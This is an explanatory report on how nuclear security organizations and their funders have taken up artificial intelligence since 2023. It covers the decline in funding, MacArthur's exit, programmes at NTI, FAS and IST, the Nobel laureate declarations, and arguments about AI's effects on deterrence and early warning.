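# How nuclear security organizations have turned toward artificial intelligence

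## The nuclear security field and its funding before the turn to AI

The nuclear security field is a loose community of non-governmental organizations that work to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons. It includes advocacy groups, think tanks, university centres, and the foundations that fund much of their work. Governments use "nuclear security" more narrowly, to mean guarding nuclear material against theft and sabotage. Funders and the groups they support use it for all work to reduce nuclear danger, from disarmament campaigns to unofficial talks between rival states.

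Since 2023 many of these organizations have started programmes, grants and training on artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on nuclear risk. People in the field disagree about the change. Some think nuclear organizations are the right ones to do this work, some want nuclear war and AI in a single portfolio of catastrophic risks, and some fear that other nuclear dangers are losing attention. Much of the dispute is about money and people, which were already scarce before the work on AI began.

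### The organizations and their traditional work

Advocacy groups such as Global Zero and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons press governments to make deep cuts in nuclear arsenals or abolish them. Think tanks such as the Stimson Center in Washington and Chatham House in London write policy research and bring officials together. University centres, including Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation and Harvard's Managing the Atom project, train many of the specialists. The field is concentrated in the United States. The Peace and Security Funders Group (2010), a network of foundations, found that less than a quarter of peace and security grant money in 2008 and 2009 went to recipients outside the country, and that university centres and scholars received 21 percent of the total.

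Longley (2020), in *Carnegie Corporation of New York Among Nuclear Security Funders*, singled out three grantmakers: the MacArthur Foundation, the Ploughshares Fund and Carnegie Corporation of New York. (The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, is a separate body.) Funders and recipients overlap, since Ploughshares makes grants but has also received money from MacArthur.

Arms control, the best-known part of the work, means negotiated limits on weapons, such as New START, the US–Russian treaty that ran until February 2026. Non-proliferation is the effort to keep more states from getting nuclear weapons, as in the 2015 agreement with Iran. Other specialists work on securing or eliminating highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials a bomb needs. Some run dialogues between rival countries, with a few officials taking part (Track 1.5) or none (Track 2). Others,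 including those at the Federation of American Scientists, use open sources to estimate how many warheads each country has, because governments publish so little.

The field's favourite example of success is the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, through which the United States paid to dismantle and secure weapons in the former Soviet Union. Benedict (2004), who then directed the MacArthur Foundation's peace and security programme, credited the idea to researchers on private grants. She compared about $2 million in philanthropy with a government programme of nearly $8 billion that had dismantled over 6,000 warheads. Benedict was a funder describing what funders had achieved, and her causal claim is hard to check. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites Mitchel Wallerstein, another MacArthur official, who observed that many analysts doubted private support had done much to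 end the Cold War. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, describes comprehensive evaluations of this kind of philanthropy as remarkably scarce. Without clear evidence that its old work succeeded, the field will also struggle to defend that work against a newer subject such as AI.

### NC3 and the AI–nuclear nexus

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the people, sensors, networks and procedures that let a state detect an attack and order, or prevent, the use of its nuclear weapons. It includes both the satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch and the rule that two officers must agree before anyone turns a key.

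The AI–nuclear nexus is wider. It covers the ways AI can affect nuclear risk, and it has three channels:

- AI can enter the command system itself. Software that sorts satellite and radar data might tell officers that missiles are on the way when none are.
- AI can improve conventional weapons and intelligence that threaten nuclear forces. A state might use image-recognition software to track an enemy's mobile missile launchers. It may keep AI far from its own warheads, yet the enemy now has a reason to fear losing its missiles and to fire them early.
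- AI can make a crisis faster or more confused. A convincing fake video of a president ordering mobilization could do so if it spread during a border clash.

How much an organization must change to work on the nexus depends on the channel. A specialist in false warnings can move to studying AI in NC3 fairly easily, because the subject is similar. But judging whether software can find a hidden launcher requires knowledge of sensors and machine learning that a career in treaty negotiation does not provide.

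Funders often group AI with space, cyber, quantum and similar technologies as emerging and disruptive technologies, so the share of funding that goes to AI is hard to isolate. For instance, when Carnegie Corporation of New York (2026) announced $8.2 million in nuclear grants, it described one strand as research on how "artificial intelligence and space" are shaping nuclear risks.

### What reorientation can mean

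An organization that turns toward AI may be relabelling its existing work, adding to it, or moving resources away from it. A think tank that has held workshops on false alarms for years is relabelling if it calls the next one "AI and early warning" and invites most of the same people. It is adding if it hires a machine-learning specialist on a new grant while everyone else carries on as before. It is moving resources if, for example, it leaves a warhead analyst's post empty and spends the salary on an AI project. These changes look similar from outside because each produces a new programme page and a report with AI in the title.

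Budgets and staff lists are better evidence of a turn toward AI than announcements, but they can also mislead. If a foundation gives a think tank $300,000 for work on AI, the think tank has gained funding. But if the foundation previously spent that money on research on North Korea, the field as a whole has only moved resources, and the think tank's accounts won't show this.

AI work crowds out other nuclear work when it takes money, staff or attention that the other work would have received. Funding is additional if it would not have gone to nuclear work at all without the AI connection. Telling the two apart requires a judgment about what a donor would have done instead, and donors seldom publish that information.

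### Four decades of departing funders

The number of private foundations supporting this work had been falling since the mid-1980s. According to a count by Wallerstein, cited by Persbo and Seyle, 75 foundations made grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and only 25 in 1994. The count doesn't measure how much money was lost, but it does show the field coming to depend on a small number of donors, any one of which could do serious damage by leaving.

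Several funders left the field. The W. Alton Jones Foundation stopped its funding in 2000. By Benedict's estimate, it had supplied $10 to $12 million of the roughly $40 million a year then going to peace and security organizations. The Merck Fund changed its priorities at about the same time. A new organization, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, entered the field in 2001 with about $50 million a year, but it often spent the money on direct operations, such as moving highly enriched uranium out of research laboratories in the former Yugoslavia. Policy groups in the United States got less of the money than they had hoped. The Hewlett Foundation made its first nuclear grants after an exploratory start in 2008 and its last in 2014, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015).

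Persbo and Seyle attribute the decline to several causes: some funders thought arms control had stalled, the end of the Cold War shifted attention to terrorism and civil wars, and arms control became a partisan issue in the United States. They also say the field failed to adapt to what donors wanted. Both work for PAX sapiens, a peacebuilding organization that makes grants, so this is partly a funder's complaint about grantees. Twenty years earlier, Benedict, also a funder, had criticized donors. She argued that short project grants and a demand for measurable results kept organizations busy writing proposals, pushed them to compete when they should have merged, and could leave them hollow. Her argument applies directly to AI, because an organization that depends on project grants has to follow whatever subject the next call for proposals covers.

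### Annual totals, 2016–2021

Manifold's *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site, lists annual totals: $45.9 million in 2016, $72.9 million in 2017, $83.7 million in 2018, $49.8 million in 2019, $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021. The totals fell by two-thirds between 2018 and 2021, but that alone does not establish that funding collapsed.

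The question's writer planned to settle it with the Peace and Security Funding Map, an online database from the Peace and Security Funders Group and the data provider Candid, and the totals presumably came from there. They are higher than the figures in the printed summary that the same two organizations publish. The *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2019) puts nuclear issues at $48.1 million in 2017, spread over 203 grants, which is a third below the figure on the forecasting site. For 2018, Longley reported an Index figure of $37 million, less than half of the site's $83.7 million.

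Late reporting accounts for some of the difference. In October 2020, Longley put the 2018 total for all peace and security grants at about $240 million. A later edition of the Index raised it to $376.8 million, as Social TV's *Peace and security funders awarded $377 million in 2018, study finds* reported, so the first count included less than two-thirds of the money. Government grants may explain more of the difference. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) links to several searches of the database, and the links show that it has a setting to include or exclude government money. Nobody has recorded which setting produced the totals on the forecasting site.

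The last figures in the series are the least reliable because the question dates from 2022, when many foundations would not yet have reported their grants for 2021. If the 2021 total was short by the same proportion as the first count for 2018, the real total was closer to $43 million. That is a rough guess, but it is close to the estimate by Toma, who had worked at the funders' group and knew its data, that private philanthropy gave about $47 million a year. A few large grants, or the way the database classifies grants, may partly explain the peak in 2017 and 2018. Funding probably fell after 2018, but the size of the decline is uncertain. The series ends two years before the turn to AI, so it can serve only as a baseline for that turn.

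The field is small by all the estimates. Toma compared her total with the $63.4 billion a year the US government spends on nuclear forces.

### Why MacArthur left

By then one donor, the MacArthur Foundation, supplied about a third of the money. It had given $460 million to nuclear security over three decades, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. In 2015 the foundation made nuclear security one of its "Big Bets", large programmes with a fixed end date. The programme aimed to end the production of weapons-usable material and eliminate stockpiles of it. The foundation wanted a stronger and more stable set of nuclear agreements and institutions by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on the material by 2030.

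The consultants MacArthur hired to assess the bet did not think it would reach its goal. *Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 228 grants to 88 organizations, worth $100.8 million. It credited grantees with producing a deep stock of policy research and keeping channels open between hostile governments. It also found that they had contributed somewhat to particular decisions, including the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina and US funding for research into submarine fuel unusable in nuclear weapons. But treaties were collapsing faster than grantees could shore them up. The consultants called most of the gains "palliative", meaning that they slowed a decline without reversing it.

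MacArthur announced in 2021 that it would leave the field after a closing programme of $30 million. In MacArthur Foundation's *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, staff explained that they "did not see a line of sight" to the goals in the time allowed. Persbo and Seyle fairly object that this explains why the foundation ended its bet on weapons material, but not why it gave up nuclear grants altogether after almost forty years in the field, when it could have set another goal. The foundation itself warned that treating the evaluation as a judgment on the wider field or on grantees' work in general would be "a misuse of this report". The exit is therefore poor evidence that traditional nuclear work fails, though other donors may well have taken it that way.

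Toma expected MacArthur's exit to leave a surprisingly small funding gap. MacArthur had averaged about $15 million a year on nuclear grants, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on catastrophic risks, planned to spend around $10 million. That left a gap of some $5 million a year once MacArthur's closing grants ran out. Toma nonetheless predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Both forecasts can be right because MacArthur gave large, flexible, multi-year grants and supported a number of organizations that had few other major funders. A new donor with a similar budget but different interests would not keep those organizations open.

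The Future Fund, a grantmaker that depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had planned to put about $10 million a year into the gap, according to *Here’s the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. That money also never came, because the fund collapsed with FTX in 2022.

### The field at the end of the closing programme

Evaluators interviewed 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024 for the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), and about half of the interviews were with grantees. They found that the field was good at producing reports, articles and events but weak at most other things. It had no shared identity. The same people had led it for decades, newcomers struggled to establish themselves, and nobody had built public support for its policies. A few grantees had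 noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, because funding was short and working conditions were poor. The evaluators concluded that old parts of the field were in transition or decline and that new parts were not yet fully established.

Ten anchor organizations had received $12.8 million, the largest share of the closing grants, partly to give them time to find other donors. Nearly half had found some replacement money, but most still doubted that they could carry on as before. Grantees have an interest in telling a departing funder that they need money, so their doubts alone are weak evidence, but the fact that fewer than half had found any replacement money supports them. Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets* compared the foundation's closures and reported that, according to grantees, nuclear security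 faced the most acute challenges.

AI played almost no part in this closing programme. MacArthur funded the anchor organizations, recruitment of a more diverse workforce, challenges to deterrence theory, and work on the security problems of nuclear power as a climate solution. In 2021, the fashionable topic to link with nuclear weapons was climate change. The evaluators' summary mentions the emergence of new technology only in passing, as one influence on how people view deterrence.

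The remaining donors had wider interests. Carnegie Corporation, by its own account the largest remaining philanthropic funder of nuclear security, wanted new thinking on advanced technologies and nuclear dangers. Longview and Founders Pledge, which joined Carnegie in a funders' consortium in 2025, took up nuclear war because of their concern about global catastrophic risks, those that could kill a large share of humanity. Those risks also include AI, so nuclear organizations that were short of money found donors who were already interested in it. Did work on AI bring the field new money, filling part of the gap MacArthur left, or did it take a share of what remained?

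## What nuclear organizations have changed since 2023

Since 2023, nuclear organizations have mostly added AI projects, usually on new grants, to the programmes they already had. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Federation of American Scientists changed the most, and both also moved older work under broader headings. The Institute for Security and Technology built a project on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). At the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Arms Control Association and the European Leadership Network, the visible change is mostly in what people write about. All six have kept their names, and none appears to have closed a nuclear programme to make room for AI.

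### The Nuclear Threat Initiative

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) was working on AI well before 2023, but as one fellow's project. Jill Hruby, who became a fellow there in November 2018, wrote a paper on AI in nuclear-weapon systems with an intern, M. Nina Miller, before joining the US Department of Energy in July 2021. According to NTI's *New NTI Paper Assesses Benefits and Risks of AI in Nuclear-Weapon Systems*, they thought that some use of AI in these systems looked inevitable and that its merits depended on the application. They wanted governments to start managing the risks while the technology was still immature.

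The Nuclear Threat Initiative added a unit called FutureSafe in early 2025 to work on AI and other emerging technologies. Its head, Dimitri Kusnezov, came from outside the organization. He is a theoretical physicist who had just left the Department of Homeland Security and had earlier been a deputy under secretary for AI at the Department of Energy. According to the organization's *Announcing FutureSafe*, his nuclear tasks are to identify what AI and related technologies could do to nuclear security, set out the risks and opportunities of AI in modernizing nuclear weapons, and encourage new tools for detecting proliferation and verifying agreements.

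Parts of FutureSafe predate it, however. NTI's existing biosecurity staff do its biological work. In 2024 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, opened a series of public talks called the NTI Innovation Forum, which NTI has since relabelled the *FutureSafe Innovation Forum*.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) also widened its statement of purpose from reducing "nuclear and biological threats" to reducing "nuclear, biological, and emerging technology threats". The new wording appears in *NTI Advances Agenda to Tackle Future Challenges*, its account of a meeting of its scientific advisers that January. The advisers discussed five themes. Two concerned AI and nuclear weapons, and the others were biosecurity, space, and the worldwide effects of nuclear use.

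Christine Wormuth, a former Secretary of the Army, inherited the wider mission when she became chief executive of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in November 2025. *Meeting the Moment* (2026), NTI's report on 2025, credits the expansion to her predecessor, the former Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz, and to Joan Rohlfing, who had been president since 2010. Rohlfing left in June 2025 to start a company with her son that will use AI to reduce nuclear risk, a sharper turn toward AI than most of what NTI did that year.

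AI played only a small part in NTI's nuclear work in 2025, much of which addressed long-standing problems. NTI, the Carnegie Endowment and Harvard's Belfer Center convened former senior officials to write a strategy against proliferation. NTI also organized a coalition in Nevada against a return to explosive nuclear testing, and the state legislature unanimously passed a resolution. It used workshops with Indian, Pakistani and Chinese experts to promote "fail-safe" reviews, in which a government checks its own safeguards against unauthorized, accidental or mistaken nuclear use.

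The Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity staff did far more with AI than its nuclear staff. They ran an exercise at the Munich Security Conference about a pandemic engineered with AI, started an international forum on AI and the life sciences, and tested AI for spotting illicit weapons work in public information. On the nuclear side, the clearest new AI element is a dialogue with the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies on US–Chinese stability, including the effects of AI and competition in space. FutureSafe took 4 percent of the organization's spending in 2025 and is named only in the spending table. A programme in its first year would be small anyway, so the figure is a poor guide to its future.

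FutureSafe's AI projects use the technology to monitor threats. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI & Tech* describes software agents that measure nuclear and biological risk in real time, and a system for spotting dangerous technologies early. This work differs from studying how a model's false alarm might mislead a commander, and counting both as "AI–nuclear work" would overstate how much NTI does on the AI–nuclear nexus.

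### The Federation of American Scientists

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), founded by scientists in 1945 in response to the atomic bomb, relabelled its nuclear work before it added AI. In October 2023 Jon Wolfsthal joined as director of Global Risk, which covered nuclear policy, the Nuclear Information Project (the team that estimates the world's nuclear arsenals) and "other emerging global threats", according to FAS's *FAS Taps Jon B. Wolfsthal as New Director of Global Risk*. Wolfsthal was a nuclear specialist who had helped negotiate New START, monitored the North Korean site at Yongbyon, and advised Global Zero.

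The Federation of American Scientists' Global Risk page lists nuclear war, pandemics, biological attack and a collision with an object from space as dangers that could cripple or destroy humanity. The list doesn't include AI, although an AI project appears further down the page. The federation now shows the same text at its web address for nuclear weapons. So the broader "Global Risk" label came from an interest in catastrophic risks in general, and the federation added AI work under it.

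In September 2024 the Future of Life Institute, best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development, gave the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) $1.5 million for 18 months of work. The federation's *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024) set out a plan for workshops, fellows, research and a closing summit on AI's effects on nuclear deterrence, as well as on biology, autonomous weapons and cyber security. FAS closed the project in May 2026 with a gala at the International Spy Museum in Washington, where it gave awards to an actor, a youth campaigner, the head of an AI industry body and two senators, all for work on AI rather than nuclear weapons (Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

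This appears to be purely additional work, funded by an outside donor for a fixed period, but some existing nuclear staff also contributed. In its March 2026 report on AI and nuclear weapons, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thanked Matt Korda and Eliana Johns, both of the Nuclear Information Project, for their contributions to the event and the text. FAS has not said how much time this took; it may have taken them a few days or several weeks. It is still the most concrete sign at any of these organizations that nuclear specialists have spent time on AI.

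The project also changed how some of its staff think. One of them, who began their career in non-proliferation, wrote for the Federation of American Scientists that they had always thought first of nuclear weapons when existential risk came up. After the 18 months, they thought much more about how AI multiplies several risks at once. A budget would not show this kind of change, because an organization can keep every nuclear post while some of its staff spend less time thinking about nuclear weapons alone.

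By March 2026 FAS was calling Wolfsthal its former director, and two months later the AI grant's work was over. FAS has continued to work on AI policy more generally. It ran a part-time fellowship on AI safety from January to June 2025, described in FAS's *Emerging Technology*, and in October 2026 it announced another group of fellows, chosen from 3,700 applicants. FAS's *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) lists their subjects as evaluating advanced models for government use, protecting against biological misuse, and training a workforce to keep AI systems safe. FAS files the fellowship under Emerging Technology, apart from Global Risk, so it is part of the growth of a general science-policy organization more than a reorientation of its nuclear staff.

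FAS has continued its older nuclear work. It still lists the Nuclear Information Project in its website's main menu, and Korda still co-writes the Nuclear Notebook, its regular estimate of nuclear forces, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Associate Director, Nuclear Information Project*. In 2025 FAS also planned a summer course to train new analysts in open-source methods, with money from Carnegie Corporation. When two people joined its board in March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that "unprecedented growth" had let it broaden its focus. If so, the AI work probably didn't displace the warhead counting, though nuclear weapons can still become a smaller share of an organization's work as its other programs grow.

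### The Institute for Security and Technology

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a technology think tank, came to the overlap between AI and nuclear security from the technology side. It divides its work into digital security, the geopolitics of technology, and innovation and catastrophic risk. None of these is purely nuclear, so IST had no traditional arms-control programme to relabel.

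In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology brought together people from policy, the military and technology to discuss AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The participants concluded that nobody had a good account of how militaries would adopt AI in these systems or certify it as safe, and that commanders and engineers needed realistic war games to test decision software under pressure. Longview Philanthropy then funded a second phase. *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) announced an executive committee and four working groups on competition in AI, the views of different countries, the technology's likely development, and norms. Sylvia Mishra leads the project, which is to produce recommendations for US Strategic Command, the National Security Council, other nuclear-armed governments and AI companies.

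IST wants to reduce the risk of accidents and escalation while "preserving effective nuclear deterrence". The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons could not endorse that goal, because it wants deterrence to end. Funding for work on AI in NC3 tends to go to projects like IST's, because people who want to make command systems safer have to work with the officers who run them. A shift toward the AI-nuclear nexus may therefore move the field from cutting arsenals toward managing them, even if no grant-maker intends it.

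Traditional nuclear groups can also gain some knowledge of AI through outside training, without creating a new unit or mission statement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* introduces a course for mid-career specialists, which Carnegie Corporation funds. The first cohort of 26, announced in April 2026, includes a participant from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of US nuclear policy, alongside officials from the Joint Staff and the Air Force.

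### The Bulletin, the Arms Control Association and the European Leadership Network

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, founded by Manhattan Project veterans, had little to reorganize because AI fits easily into its article categories, which are nuclear risk, climate change, disruptive technologies and biosecurity. The magazine filed *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026), which reports on a meeting about AI and nuclear weapons, under both nuclear risk and disruptive technologies.

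The Bulletin's best-known product is the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic estimate of how close humanity is to destroying itself. In January 2026 the Bulletin's experts moved it from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The headline of Harris's interview with Wolfsthal, *Looming Threat of Nuclear Weapons, AI and Climate Crisis Move Doomsday Clock*, lists AI second among the causes. Wolfsthal was then still at FAS and had served on the Bulletin's Science and Security Board, which sets the Clock. Because the Clock combines every danger into a single number, nobody can tell how many of the four seconds were due to AI. The Clock is good evidence that the Bulletin considers AI among the most serious dangers, but it is no evidence that the Bulletin thinks less about nuclear weapons.

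There is less evidence of a turn toward AI at the Arms Control Association and the European Leadership Network, a London-based group that works on European security. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026), published in the association's magazine in September 2026, includes reporting from Rome by Daryl Kimball, the association's executive director. The article quotes Nikita Gryazin, a fellow at the European Leadership Network, who had written a commentary on the event it covers. An article and a commentary show interest, but they take little effort and don't amount to a reorientation.

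The association's other work looks more traditional. It partners with a coalition of physicists that brought 27 people to Washington in 2025 to argue for arms control and disarmament in 52 congressional offices.

### The Nobel laureates in Chicago and Rome

Some of the same people organized two meetings a year apart, and each meeting ended with a declaration, which makes the two easier to compare than most mission statements. The physicists Brian Schmidt and David Gross had the idea for the first, which brought about 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts to the University of Chicago in July 2025, on the 80th anniversary of the first atomic test. According to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), the hosts were the Bulletin, the university's Existential Risk Lab, the Outrider Foundation and Pugwash, a network of scientists that has worked on disarmament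 since the 1950s.

Nuclear specialists did the teaching at the Nobel Laureate Assembly in Chicago. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* describes Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute standing at an eighth-floor window and pointing out which parts of the skyline a single bomb would destroy. The journalist had come to ask about AI, and about a dozen experts told him that militaries would inevitably combine it with nuclear weapons and were probably doing so already. But AI was not the meeting's purpose, and only one of the nine calls in the declaration dealt with AI and other emerging technologies (Nobel Laureate Assembly, 2025).

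For its second meeting, held in July 2026 on the Pope's estate at Castel Gandolfo outside Rome, the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War became the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War. This is the closest thing to a renaming in this field. More than 200 people came. Clarke's list includes staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, religious leaders, and nuclear experts from over 30 institutions. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) describes the meeting's purposes as addressing the new dangers that AI and nuclear weapons create and building public pressure to reduce them.

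The resulting declaration, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), has six principles. The first five are mainly about AI or cover it together with nuclear weapons, and the last is about nuclear disarmament. The demands changed as follows.

| Subject | Chicago, July 2025 | Rome, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | Stronger human control and more time for decisions | A treaty against "reckless integration" of AI |
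| AI development in general | More dialogue between states | A coordinated slowdown, liability for developers, and no fully automated self-improvement without a way to monitor and halt it |
| Nuclear testing | Keep the moratorium and bring the test-ban treaty into force | No demand |
| Missile defence | No massive new investment in strategic defences | No demand |
| Weapons in space | Reaffirm and update the Outer Space Treaty | No demand |
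| Arms talks | Immediate US–Russian talks on a successor to New START, and talks with China | Resume negotiations, with no treaty or country named |
| Abolition | The only way to end the risk, with practical steps first | Talks within an agreed, time-bound framework on eliminating nuclear weapons |
| Launch procedures | At least two people in any decision to use nuclear force | Lower alert levels and an end to launch-on-warning postures |

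Nuclear weapons were demoted less than the order of the principles suggests. Disarmament comes sixth, but its section is the longest of the six, and the laureates went further on abolition in Rome than in Chicago. The Rome principles did, however, drop the details about the test ban, missile defence, space, and research into the effects of nuclear war. Arms-control specialists have the most to offer a government on these subjects, which were still unresolved a year after Chicago.

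Some older proposals are now being made with AI as the reason. The laureates in Rome asked nuclear-armed states to carry out fail-safe reviews to prevent AI from taking control of their forces or manipulating them. NTI had already persuaded the US government to carry out such a review, between 2022 and 2024, to guard against mistakes and unauthorized launches of every kind.

The organizers and their allies did not agree on what the declaration was mainly about. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which helped initiate the meeting, presented the declaration as a call for abolition and put AI second in the Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026). In its headline, the Arms Control Association described the laureates as slowing two arms races and listed AI first. Groups can thus use the Rome text to appeal for either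 disarmament or AI regulation.

The Rome meeting took place on Vatican property two months after Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI, and its guest list was much wider than Chicago's. A different declaration was to be expected from different guests, so the change doesn't show the priorities of the whole field. But Pugwash and the laureates' group chose that setting and guest list for their second meeting, when they could have held another on nuclear war alone.

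### Ploughshares

The pull toward AI does not seem equally strong across nuclear organizations. Ploughshares has to raise the money for its grants from donors each year, so it has good reason to follow their interests. Yet its 2025 annual report, *Steadfast in a Fractured World*, mentions AI only once, as one of the subjects that a new network of women leaders might take on. The opening letter by its president, Emma Belcher, discusses war, authoritarianism, weakening restraints on nuclear use, and the shortage of money in the field, but not AI.

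Ploughshares lists nearly 60 grants for the year to June 2025, and none of their stated purposes refers to AI. The money went to groups that monitor the weapons laboratories, groups seeking compensation for people exposed to radiation, talks on Korea and the Middle East, and campaigns in Congress. FAS received a grant for its analysis of the world's nuclear weapons in the same year that it was spending money from the Future of Life Institute on AI. Some of the grants are general enough that recipients could have spent part of the money on AI, so the list shows what Ploughshares wanted to support but not everything its grantees did.

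Ploughshares has nevertheless widened its work in other directions. It started the women's network with the foundation Horizon 2045 and The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other senior figures. The network is meant to address nuclear weapons alongside climate change, public health, human rights and new technology. Samara Dun, the new executive director, spent years working on homelessness and climate, and wants to connect the nuclear cause with broader movements for justice. The fellowship that Ploughshares runs with Horizon 2045 took in a third group in August 2026, according to Ploughshares' *Nuclear Futures Fellows* (2026). It promotes "cross-issue awareness" but remains a programme for building the nuclear field. Nuclear organizations evidently feel pressure to link their subject with other issues, and AI is only one of those they can choose.

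Belcher has almost certainly heard the case for AI, since she was in Chicago in July 2025 and at Longview's summit for nuclear donors that October. The grant list ends before either event, so it cannot show whether they changed her mind. Ploughshares' more recent fundraising appeal for the end of 2026, *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026), does not include AI in its account of today's nuclear threats. That account has a map of what a 300-kiloton warhead would do to Washington, a count of the weapons held by nine countries, and a guide to which victims of radiation can now claim compensation.

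## The case for nuclear organizations working on AI

Nuclear organizations have two separate reasons to work on AI. First, AI may be changing the nuclear problem, in which case a specialist who ignores it will misjudge deterrence, warning and escalation. Second, the people trying to control AI may need skills that nuclear specialists already have, such as checking whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Advocates often combine these reasons, but an organization can accept one and reject the other. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* separates them, calling the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons imperfect and treating AI's effect on deterrence as the more important question.

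### AI as part of the nuclear problem

A country that hides nuclear missiles in submarines can wait in a crisis, because it expects the submarines to survive an attack and strike back. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who serves on the Bulletin board that sets the Doomsday Clock, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that an enemy with AI and better sensors might find the submarines, and would then have more reason to attack first. If submarines became easier to find, an analyst who still assumed they were safe would give bad advice about how many a country needs and how long its leaders can wait.

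Warning systems raise a similar problem. In November 1979, a training tape mistakenly loaded into a working US command computer set off a false alarm. Lin thinks an AI system that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains the same data that a real attack would produce. Only someone who could check information beyond the sensor data would have known that the alarm was false.

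A government can keep a promise of human control over nuclear weapons and still leave its leader dependent on software. The United States, Britain and France have all made such promises, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the same principle. But Lin describes a system in which software does everything from interpreting satellite data to giving the national leader a confident recommendation. The leader still decides, but has nothing except the software to go on. NTI's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, which draws on interviews with 32 experts, reports the same worry that a human in the loop may be necessary but not enough.

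The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a way to tell more dangerous uses of AI from less dangerous ones in *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025). The paper covers roughly the three channels of the AI–nuclear nexus. In each case the danger depends on what role people keep, whether the AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Suppose that software scans radar data while officers watch the raw signals on other screens. The officers can overrule the software if it makes a mistake. If the air force then removes those screens, the software becomes much more dangerous even though its error rate hasn't changed. A computer scientist could measure the error rate, but it takes a nuclear specialist to say what the officers would do next and how many minutes they would have.

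CNAS's recommendations to US policymakers include building expertise on the subject, bringing AI into nuclear diplomacy, and writing criteria for when people must stay involved in a decision. The government could hire experts directly, so the report doesn't by itself show that a think tank or a campaign group needs an AI programme. But these groups exist largely to advise and criticize officials, and they will struggle to do that if they can't judge whether the criteria are sound.

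Carnegie Corporation of New York funded seven projects on new technology in 2025 to learn how new technologies alter deterrence, whether they make nuclear crises more or less likely, and whether they help or hinder future arms agreements, according to its *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). All three questions are about nuclear weapons, with technology as a possible cause of change. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, is studying whether new technologies threaten mobile launchers on land and at sea. The Arms Control Association is working with the European Leadership Network and an AI risk centre on safety recommendations for AI in nuclear operations. That grant is worth $500,000, so the two organizations are doing more on AI than their articles alone suggest.

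Few nuclear specialists are ready for such work. In Carnegie Corporation of New York's *How Are Modern Technologies Affecting Nuclear Risks?* (2025), Julia Berghofer of the European Leadership Network said it was still unusual for a nuclear expert to have a strong technical background, or for a technical expert to know about nuclear weapons. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator*, the mid-career course, addresses this gap by giving participants direct experience with AI tools and the people who build them.

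### Where AI changes a nuclear decision

Grantees have reason to agree that the knowledge gaps a funder lists are wide, since the list shows what it wants to fund. Zia Mian and Alexander Glaser, who run Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, disagreed despite winning a grant from Carnegie Corporation of New York. They told Carnegie there was "little evidence" that technology from the past decade had significantly changed any country's nuclear strategy. They saw mostly newer versions of old weapons, along with predictions driven by over-promising and by corporate and military interests.

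This is a good objection to anyone who says that AI has already transformed deterrence. It is a weaker objection to learning about AI, because showing that a claim is inflated takes technical knowledge. Princeton is using its own grant to evaluate what the new technologies can do. Exaggerated claims can also have real effects. Daniel Kroth of the University of California, Berkeley, told Carnegie Corporation of New York that leaders respond to a technology as they perceive it. China might build more launchers if it believed, even wrongly, that American software could find its existing ones.

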